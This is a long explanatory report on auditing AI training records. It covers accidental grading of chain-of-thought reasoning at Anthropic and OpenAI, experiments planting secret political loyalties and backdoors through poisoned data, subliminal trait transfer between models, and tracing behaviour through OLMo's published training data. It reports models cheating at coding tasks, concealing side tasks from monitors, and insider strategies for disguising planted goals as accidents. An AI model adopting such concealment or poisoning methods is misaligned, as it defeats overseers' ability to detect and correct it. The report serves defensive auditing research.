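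If someone has planted a secret loyalty in a model, the model might mention its principal in its chain of thought, and that could be the developer's best chance of discovering the loyalty. Training the model not to mention the principal there would remove that chance.

Both companies therefore try not to reward or penalise the reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's training and safety tests, to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI monitors the reasoning as one of several safeguards, along with safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

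### Anthropic's three incidents

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, counts three occasions on which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to the training process. The first involved Claude Opus 4. According to the group's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid the practice.

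The second was a technical error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it affected under 0.01% of reinforcement-learning episodes (Anthropic's word for rollouts). These fell disproportionately in the later parts of training, and all of them involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The share is tiny, but a model might well respond to such requests by reasoning about whether to do something harmful, and a grader could have reacted to that reasoning.

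The third error was far larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning rollouts, the code that computed the reward could see its reasoning. The error occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, in office work, and in a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected the training of at least two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic disclosed it.

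The effect of such an error depends on how the reward code uses the reasoning. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score with or without it. But Anthropic says that in some cases the code included preference models, a kind of reward model. A preference model could easily give an answer a lower score because the reasoning contained a plan to cut corners. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

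It also mentions a second exception to its rule. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from earlier models' transcripts, which Anthropic had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. If a filter removes transcripts whose reasoning looks bad, the next model learns to imitate reasoning that looks good. This filtering involves no grader or reward, so a search of grader inputs alone would miss it.

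The incidents also show how a company can misdescribe its own training in good faith. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. The April update repeats nearly the same sentence, but adds the word "generally" and soon afterward describes the 8% error. The February sentence was wrong about the run, but as far as outsiders can tell it accurately described Anthropic's policy, so an auditor who had only the policy would have had no reason to doubt the sentence.

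### How easily a check could have caught the errors

Redwood speculates that the larger error happened because many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, any of them could make this mistake, and nobody was responsible for making sure that none did.

Redwood Research suggests that someone could have looked at 100 random examples of the exact text that reached the reward function or reward model, and this simple check might have been enough. If 8% of rollouts were affected, a random sample of 100 would include none of them only about once in 4,000 tries. The person checking would also have needed to know that the text was not supposed to contain reasoning, and Redwood suspects that poor communication may have been part of the problem.

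The same check of 100 random samples would have had only about a 1% chance of including a rollout affected by the smaller error, which occurred at a rate of 0.01%. The reader would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Taking a few samples from every environment and every type of request would be more efficient, because a fault in an environment's code will usually affect many of the rollouts that use it. Redwood also suggests concentrating some of the checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

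Redwood also proposes testing the grader instead of reading its input. A program would take a random rollout, change only the reasoning, and rerun the reward function. If the score changes by more than it usually varies between identical runs, the reasoning must be reaching the grader. This test could run automatically on a huge number of rollouts. It is also more useful than checking for exposure because it measures whether the reasoning affects the score, so it would not flag the spreadsheet program that received the reasoning and ignored it.

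Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. These are guesses about systems Redwood hasn't seen. Even if they are several times too low, the effort would have been small for a company training a frontier model.

Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its case that Mythos Preview was safe, and doesn't regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Redwood mainly worries that companies will have to get many such details right once their models are dangerous, while leaving more of the work to AI systems that may overlook errors like this or even cause them. Anthropic largely concedes the point. It reports that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation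 and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, and says that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. It had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to keep the reasoning out of training, and OpenAI's models did seem to write down their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its graders had been reading the reasoning too. Redwood had not detected this from the models' behaviour or from what it had heard.

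### OpenAI's scan of its earlier runs

According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when training was grading the chain of thought. When OpenAI ran it over earlier training runs, it found that language models used as graders had seen the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of its post about the incident and revised it in response to the criticism.

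The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. A random check of 100 grader inputs would have had about a 22% chance of missing all of these, so an automatic scan was safer than a spot check.

The simplest scan of this kind would search for each stored rollout's reasoning in the text that the grader received, so the developer must have kept the grader's full input. If it kept only the rollout and the score, it could try to rebuild the input with the grading code. It would need the code from that run, because a later version might have fixed the fault without anyone noticing it, and inputs rebuilt with that version would not show the fault.

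OpenAI next had to find out whether the exposure had done any harm, and it used two main tests.

In the first comparison, OpenAI had one grader score answers with the reasoning visible and another score them without it, then measured how often the two agreed. As a baseline, it measured how often two graders agreed when neither could see the reasoning and their instructions were worded slightly differently. The agreement rates were similar, so seeing the reasoning made no more measurable difference than a small change in wording.

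For the second test, OpenAI used its *monitorability score*, which measures how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. The models' scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the fault had made no difference to its score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Retraining is the stronger evidence, and OpenAI reported none in the goblin investigation.

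### What the tests could have missed

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the fault probably did little damage. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining doubts mostly concern effects too small or too specific for either test to detect.

OpenAI's comparison of graders is quite noisy. Redwood supposes, for illustration, that two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because they are worded differently. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in another 1% of cases, the comparison might not show it. A small average difference could also come from a large difference in a few rollouts, and those rollouts could matter most.

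In an example from Redwood, a model mentions a hidden wish for power in 0.1% of the rollouts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader penalises each mention. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the wish. Nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same. Both of OpenAI's tests would find no problem, but the model would still have the wish and the developer would have lost the evidence of it.

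Only 15 in a million rollouts would be involved (0.1% of 1.5%). Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher in the main text, apparently by mistake, since a footnote calculates it with 1% instead of 0.1%. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, as the footnote supposes it might have, 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure at the higher rate and 150 million at the lower one.

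Redwood thinks even a fraction this small might amount to more reinforcement learning than nearly all published studies have used to test how quickly training makes reasoning less informative. The argument is weaker at the corrected figure, but Redwood can't check whether it holds because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning it did as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI tried to answer this with further experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning and measured changes in properties such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments put more samples under pressure than the fault had in any released model, and the amounts of training OpenAI tried did not change the properties it measured. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties but is less sure about rare admissions of bad motives, which training might remove at a different speed. It would like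 OpenAI to repeat the experiments with those admissions as the target.

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking example was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may well be right, because people or monitoring models read many rollouts during training and would probably have noticed if one in a thousand mentioned a wish for power. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the fault suppressed something of this sort.

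Even then, Redwood expects that the model's reasoning would usually reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have to plan it. But the developer would lose the occasional remark about motives that the model makes when it has nothing to plan. Such a remark could be very useful to someone investigating a secret loyalty, since a model might go for months without an opportunity to act on that loyalty.

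How convincing this evidence is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood considers the post very reasonable if the undisclosed facts support it, but says it would not be convincing at all if OpenAI were choosing what to report in order to reassure people. The outside review improved the public evidence, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. But Redwood reviewed only what OpenAI chose to show it and could not search the training records.

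### Other reasons why a model might hide its reasoning

A developer that finds a model leaving important things out of its reasoning can't assume that a faulty grader caused this, because several ordinary parts of training can have the same effect.

Anthropic tested its models on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which the model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. One might expect roughly this drop if graders had penalised Opus 4.6 for its reasoning. Anthropic suggested another explanation, that its newer models learn early in training from the written reasoning of older ones. Some of those older models came from a training process that could have directly penalised unwanted content in the reasoning. Anthropic suggested this two months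 before it disclosed the larger error, and both causes may have contributed.

Mythos Preview was also slightly better at completing a side task unnoticed. When it reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the 8% error affected this ability, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable in general than its predecessors.

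Training on the answers alone can change the reasoning as well. A researcher at Redwood Research guesses that this is a larger problem at Anthropic than the accidents were. Claude does not always distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer, so a reward that shapes one may shape the other. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, saw another possible cause when they compared two reinforcement-learning runs in which models learned to cheat at coding tasks. The model that was penalized for drifting too far from its starting point gave reasoning that did not match what it did, while the model without the penalty cheated openly. Two small runs are weak evidence, but the penalty is a common setting that nobody would flag as suspicious in a record.

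Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on a paraphrase, which would have erased most of any hidden code. The two copies performed about equally well, so the wording probably held no hidden information that helped with mathematics. The test could not show whether Opus 4.6 was leaving things out of its reasoning.

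GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models that OpenAI's fault affected, is very bad at controlling its reasoning on request. Researchers gave models instructions such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. This makes deliberate concealment less likely. It is less relevant to Redwood's example, because training could make a subject come up less often even in a model that cannot avoid it on command.

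### Searching old runs for a planted goal

OpenAI could search its old runs because the fault was easy to define. The detector only had to check whether the grader's input contained the reasoning, not judge whether anything was harmful. Some ways of planting a goal would leave equally definite signs. For example, a developer could search every grader's instructions for the names of people and companies, or compare the files a run opened with a list of approved files. When researchers describe a new attack, the developer can write a detector for it and run it on all the records it has kept, including those of runs that finished before anyone had thought of the attack.

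Investigators could extend Redwood's test, which changes one part of a rollout and scores it again, by replacing one company's name with a rival's in thousands of stored answers and checking whether the scores change. This would work even on a reward model, whose preferences are in its weights rather than in readable instructions. The investigators would still have to guess which names to try, and they would have the same trouble with noise as OpenAI, because a preference that changes one score in a thousand is hard to detect in a sample but might be enough to shape a model over millions of rollouts.

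An insider could also create this fault on purpose. Someone who had planted a loyalty through the fine-tuning data could let a grader see the reasoning and have it penalise any mention of the principal. If anyone found the exposure, it would look like the mistake that both companies have made by accident. With a history of who changed and reviewed the environment's code, investigators would know whom to question, but not whether that person had made an honest mistake. A grader that reacted strongly to one name, however, would be hard to explain as an accident.

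After finding the change, the developer would still have the same problem OpenAI had. It might know exactly which examples an employee had slipped into a run, and on what day, but not whether the model had learned the goal. Testing the model might not settle this, particularly if the goal depended on a trigger the investigators didn't know. The safer course would be to go back to the last checkpoint before the change and train again without the bad examples, provided the developer had kept that checkpoint and had enough computing power. It would then have to do the same for any later model trained on the first one's outputs.

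## Reading the training data for a planted loyalty

OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for accidents in their records, and neither could be sure what it had missed. Researchers who plant the harm themselves can tell what a search missed, because they know exactly which examples are poisoned. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave language models a secret loyalty to a politician, then compared questioning the finished models with reading their training data as ways to find it. Reading the data worked much better, although the conditions favoured it.

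### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They taught the models to encourage users towards political violence, sabotage and other extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician, whom they don't name. Otherwise, the models were to behave like ordinary assistants.

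The training data consisted of about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extremist who supported the chosen politician. In the others it refused, either because the user was not an extremist or because the user supported somebody else. The refusals made the loyalty more selective. A model trained without them showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about another politician, compared with at most 1% for the three main models. The refusals also make a reviewer's job harder, because a reviewer reading them would see only a model behaving well.

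In new conversations that met both conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. Another model judged whether the loyalty appeared. It agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 checks, and all five errors were false alarms, so the true rate is probably a little lower.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone. Their *static* audits used fixed prompts, such as asking the model whom it served or writing the start of a confession for it to finish. They collected 30 answers with each of five techniques. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, the detection rate was 0% for every technique and every model, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. With the name, the rates for the three main models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique. Petri, an automated auditor that improvises whole conversations,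 did no better without the name. However, the samples were small enough that a true rate of about 2% could have produced no detections in 150 answers, so a more persistent auditor might have found something.

### What a simple monitor found in the data

To test how well a reader of the data could find the poison, Lamerton and Roger mixed it into WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on each of three mixtures, in which the poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They kept the poison at about 48,000 exposures and diluted it by adding more ordinary conversations. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met its conditions.

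The monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on how concerning they were as training data, from 1 ("completely fine") to 5 ("very concerning"), and briefly explained each rating. The prompt did not mention politicians, loyalties or poisoning, so the monitor was given less information than some of the auditors who had failed.

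Lamerton and Roger measured its *precision*, which is the share of conversations rated 5 that really were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Rated 5 | Rated 5 and poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision doesn't count the poisoned conversations that the monitor missed. The three samples together would contain about 22 poisoned conversations on average, and the monitor gave nine of them, or roughly 40%, the top rating. If the poison included the refusals, some of the conversations the monitor missed would have looked good to any reader.

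The monitor also raised two false alarms in every sample, so its precision fell only because there was less poison to find. Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest fraction, a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. This seems right when a reviewer has only three flagged conversations to read and one of them encourages political violence. But with counts this small, another sample of 100 could easily have produced no true alarms.

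A poisoned conversation would also give the auditors the politician's name and the kind of user, which they had lacked. When given both, the static audits detected the loyalty in 13% of answers from the main 7-billion-weight model. In a separate test of the same model, they detected it 18% of the time with the right politician's name and 4% to 8% of the time with the names of four others. An investigator could therefore use one suspicious example to test for loyalty to a specific politician instead of running an open-ended search.

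However, this would have worked badly on the three models trained on diluted poison. Even when Petri had full information, it brought out the loyalty in only three of 60 conversations with them. For these models, the training data was much better evidence than anything they could be prompted to say.

### How often a sample misses the poison

If a fraction *f* of a large dataset is poisoned, the chance that *n* random examples are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for a sample of 100 and the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example.

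| Poisoned share | Chance that 100 examples include none | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 1 in 630,000 | 23 |
| 6.25% | 0.16% | 47 |
| 3.125% | 4.2% | 95 |
| 250 documents in 10 million (0.0025%) | 99.75% | About 120,000 |

So 100 examples were enough for the mixtures in the experiment but would be almost useless in the last case.

The reader also has to recognise the poison. If the monitor flags only 40% of poisoned examples, and 3.125% of the data is poisoned, the chance that a sample of 100 produces no true alarm rises from about 4% to 28%. If 250 documents in ten million are poisoned, the sample needed for a 95% chance of a true alarm rises from 120,000 to about 300,000.

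A developer could have the monitor read all ten million documents instead. At the rates in the experiment, it would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents and roughly 200,000 harmless ones. Those rates come from chatbot conversations and could be very different for web pages or code. But even if the monitor flagged only one harmless document in a thousand, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a single flag would no longer justify much of an investigation.

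Records of where documents came from could make the search much more manageable. Banerjee and Aarne define data auditing as filtering for poisoned content combined with auditable records of what data the developer used and where it came from. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from one supplier, who had provided 5,000 in total. A reviewer who read 100 random documents from that supplier would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the poison. The reviewer could also compare how often the monitor flagged each supplier's documents. If it normally flags 2% of clean documents by mistake, it would flag this supplier's documents almost twice as often as everyone else's. An attacker could weaken both checks by spreading the documents over hundreds of websites, but this would be harder for an employee who could write to only one dataset.

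### How much poison an attacker needs

The figure of 250 documents, which Banerjee and Aarne also used, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The ten million is only an illustration. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the pre-training data. They could not plant the backdoor reliably with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

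The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without any further training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but Banerjee and Aarne assumed 1,150 in their calculation about filters. The amount of poison in that calculation should therefore be about 50% larger, though it would still be a tiny share of the data.

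In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

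Planting a goal may take many more than 250 documents. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. The model learned this completely from fewer than 900 examples, whereas learning the loyalty took the whole file of about 60,000. An attacker who needed 48,000 poisoned conversations in a dataset of ten million would be much easier to catch than one who needed 250, because a random sample of about 620 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned one. More complicated goals may leave more evidence in the data, at least when the attacker teaches them by direct demonstration.

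The gibberish documents would also be easy to recognise, since no ordinary web page breaks off into hundreds of random words from several languages. If investigators later learned the trigger, they could find every copy by searching the entire archive instead of sampling it.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for a related reason. The attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects them, so even an insider who knows the current filters can't tailor examples to evade filters developed later.

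### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Better filters will not help much if the examples contain nothing objectionable, as in subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the hidden transfer of traits between models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment.

1. The researchers give a model, the *teacher*, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats.
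2. They ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a *student*, which starts as a copy of the same model but does not get the cat prompt, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a small open Qwen model. They also reported that misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student, and that computer code and written reasoning, not only numbers, could carry traits.

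In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) generally found a stronger effect with politicians than with animals. In one case, about 78% of a Qwen student's answers named Donald Trump, compared with about 0.06% for a control student trained on numbers from a copy of the model with no special prompt.

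Given one number sequence from a teacher and one from the control, a simple classifier trained to tell them apart would have identified the teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a human reviewer or a monitor like Haiku would find nothing to object to. Every example in this dataset came from the biased teacher, so a reviewer who sampled 100 would have 100 poisoned examples and still see only lists of numbers.

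Favouring a politician is very different from having a loyalty that a model hides and acts on, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and learned skills can also transfer from a teacher model to a student. In one test, the student learned from the answers to general instructions given by a teacher that was better at counting letters. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%.

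### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences generally carried a trait only when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that starts with the same weights as the teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move in a direction aligned with the teacher.

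Suppose two models are identical, and somebody slightly changes the weights of one, the teacher, to give it a preference for cats. This also slightly changes its other outputs, including the numbers it writes. The other model, the student, is then trained to reproduce those numbers. Because the student starts with the weights the teacher had before the change, this training tends to move its weights partly in the direction the teacher's moved, which gives it some of the preference for cats. In a model with quite different weights, learning to reproduce the numbers need not affect its preference for cats.

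The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far. It also doesn't directly cover the usual experiment, in which the teacher has a special prompt but unchanged weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in this case the prompt pushes the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, called a *steering vector*, and the student learns to push its own activity the same way. When adding such a vector directly to a model failed to make it prefer an animal, as with raccoons and giraffes, the preference did not transfer through training either. The vectors also worked less reliably on text from a different model. Tang and colleagues are more doubtful about this explanation. In their experiments, the vector's effect no longer clearly predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

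Other experiments confirm that the starting model matters a great deal, but they don't show that the teacher and student must share one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none in 1,000 before training. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* did not pass to a different model. A Nemotron student scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, and its control scored 9.3%.

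Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations, using much smaller models. When the student and teacher started from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control student. Among these, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and a different order of pre-training data, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points. But the largest increase in this second group was 61.1 points, so an attacker who could test many combinations might find one that worked unusually well.

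A developer can't rule out subliminal learning just because its teacher and student models come from different families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which ordinary prose transferred preferences between model families more readily than numbers did. Some poisoned data has also evaded content filters.

### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues describe subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model's answers named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but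 only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

Tang and colleagues got a preference to transfer while training all the weights, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. But their model had only 160 million weights, and Nief and colleagues mainly studied models with 4 and 7 billion, so neither result settles what would happen in a frontier model. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published the details of its method.

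The effect also depends on the model and the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral. Training Qwen on numbers from teacher models that favored dogs, elephants or tigers made the student models less likely to name those animals.

This attack would be of little use to an outsider who could not test it on the target model. But an insider might be able to train a few student models from the company's own checkpoint, keep the dataset that worked best and delete the rest. The dataset they kept would look no more suspicious than the others.

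### Knowing which model wrote each example

Results from Tang and colleagues suggest one way a reviewer might detect such a dataset. They made artificial sequences in which each number appeared as often as in the biased teacher's output, but in random order. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in somewhat larger OLMo models. For some models, then, a reviewer might notice that certain numbers were too common. But the reviewer would need a clean dataset from the same model for comparison, and so would have to know which model generated the suspect dataset.

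A record of how the data was made could give a much plainer warning. In the basic experiment, the numbers look harmless, but the teacher's system prompt reads "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." If the developer keeps the prompt with the data, a reviewer can see that something is wrong without examining the numbers. The same would be true if the prompt named a politician.

A careful attacker would build the preference into the teacher's weights and leave the prompt blank, so the record should identify the exact checkpoint that wrote the examples, preferably by its hash. The reviewer could check whether anyone had approved that checkpoint, what went into its training, and whether it shared a starting model with the student. An unapproved checkpoint from the student's model family would be a good reason to hold back the data, even if every example looked harmless.

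Reviewers could reserve warnings for data that came from an unapproved checkpoint, was generated with an unexplained system prompt, or has no recorded source. Flagging all data from related models would be impractical because developers often reuse their earlier models' outputs, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on most of their datasets.

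If a teacher looked suspicious, the developer could keep the original questions, have an approved model answer them again, and train on the new answers. Regenerating 10,000 short answers would cost very little. The developer would lose any legitimate skill that only the suspect teacher had, and the approved model would have to be free of any planted loyalty.

In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher writes none of the training text. The student writes a passage, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Tang and colleagues removed passages containing the target animal or related words, and the preference still transferred to the student. A few hundred different passages, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 passages. An archive of the text alone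 would contain only ordinary documents and the student's continuations of them. The developer would have to list the teacher as an input to the run, as it would a dataset or a grader.

Testing the teacher may not reveal how much of a bias it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for bears by training them on specially written documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preferences it expresses. If that data came from another model, the reviewer would need the same records for that model and for any model that had taught it.

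## OLMo: tracing behaviour through a fully published training record

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes almost everything that goes into its OLMo language models. Outsiders can therefore try to trace a model's behaviour back to its training and check one another's results, which they cannot do with the records that OpenAI and Anthropic searched. Nobody is known to have planted a goal in OLMo, but researchers have used its training record to trace faults that arose by accident.

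### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2's newest language models are the five in the Olmicro suite, released on 30 November 2026, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the training data, the code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, most saved every 1,000 steps. Ai2 has also released logs and some shorter experiments with the models' architecture. However, the five models are *base models*, which have not been through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that produce an assistant.

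Researchers have to use older releases to study those later stages. *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, comes with its fine-tuning data and the problems used in reinforcement learning. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by a member of the team, explains that the coding reward came from running the model's program on test cases. Anyone with the problem and its tests can therefore calculate the reward for a given program.

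Outsiders can also use the record to rebuild parts of a run. Ai2 describes a study in which researchers restarted OLMo from its public checkpoints and added new facts roughly every 100 steps. They kept the rest of each batch the same, so any change in what the model knew had to come from the added text.

The record still has gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers that became OLMo 2's preference data, and outsiders can read that data but can't examine GPT-4o's weights. The tests for a coding problem don't show which programs the model wrote during the run, so investigators would also need the rollouts. Publishing data and weights together doesn't prove that the weights came from that data. An outsider could check this only by repeating some or all of the run.

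Stanford's Marin project differs mainly in that it documents its experiments publicly as they run. Outsiders who keep copies could notice if someone later changed the account of an experiment. When a developer releases the whole record at the end, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with.

Some large models have also been fully published. In September 2026, an institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion weights, along with its data, code and checkpoints, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. But most research on tracing has used OLMo. A company with equally good private records could use the same methods.

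### Matching text with OLMoTrace

The simplest way to search such a record is to look for the model's words in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for any answer from an OLMo model.

1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text. It doesn't let a match run past the end of a sentence or line, and it drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
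2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the speed test, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing them at random if there are more.
4. It merges matches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words resemble those of the question and answer together.

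For OLMo's 32-billion-weight model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in 4.46 seconds on average. It uses an index because reading through the text each time would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the tool looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in the index. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries. Each section of the index covers at most 500 billion tokens, so a lookup takes about 40 comparisons, and the tool can run many lookups at once.

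Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found ten documents with the same words. If Ai2 had removed any one of them, the model would probably still have learned the fact from the others.

The text that caused an answer may also share no long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool often failed to rank the true source first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on an OLMo model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only 1% in its decisions. Decisions are presumably much shorter, which would explain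 some of the difference, but an investigator looking for a planted goal would care most about the decision.

The index would be more useful if a backdoor's trigger were a fixed phrase. Investigators could then search the index for text from the user's message instead of the model's answer, and an unusual phrase that also appeared in a few hundred training documents would be a very good lead.

### Estimating what caused an answer

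*Training-data attribution* tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but doing this for billions of documents would take far too much computation. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining.

Suppose *f* is the log-probability that the model gives the suspicious answer, and a developer removes one example *z* from a training set of *n*. The estimated change in *f* is

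Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the example, and its gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), shows how a small change in each weight affects that error. ∇*f* does the same for the suspicious answer. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply error over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If training on *z* made the suspicious answer more likely, Δ*f* is negative, because removing *z* would make the answer less likely.

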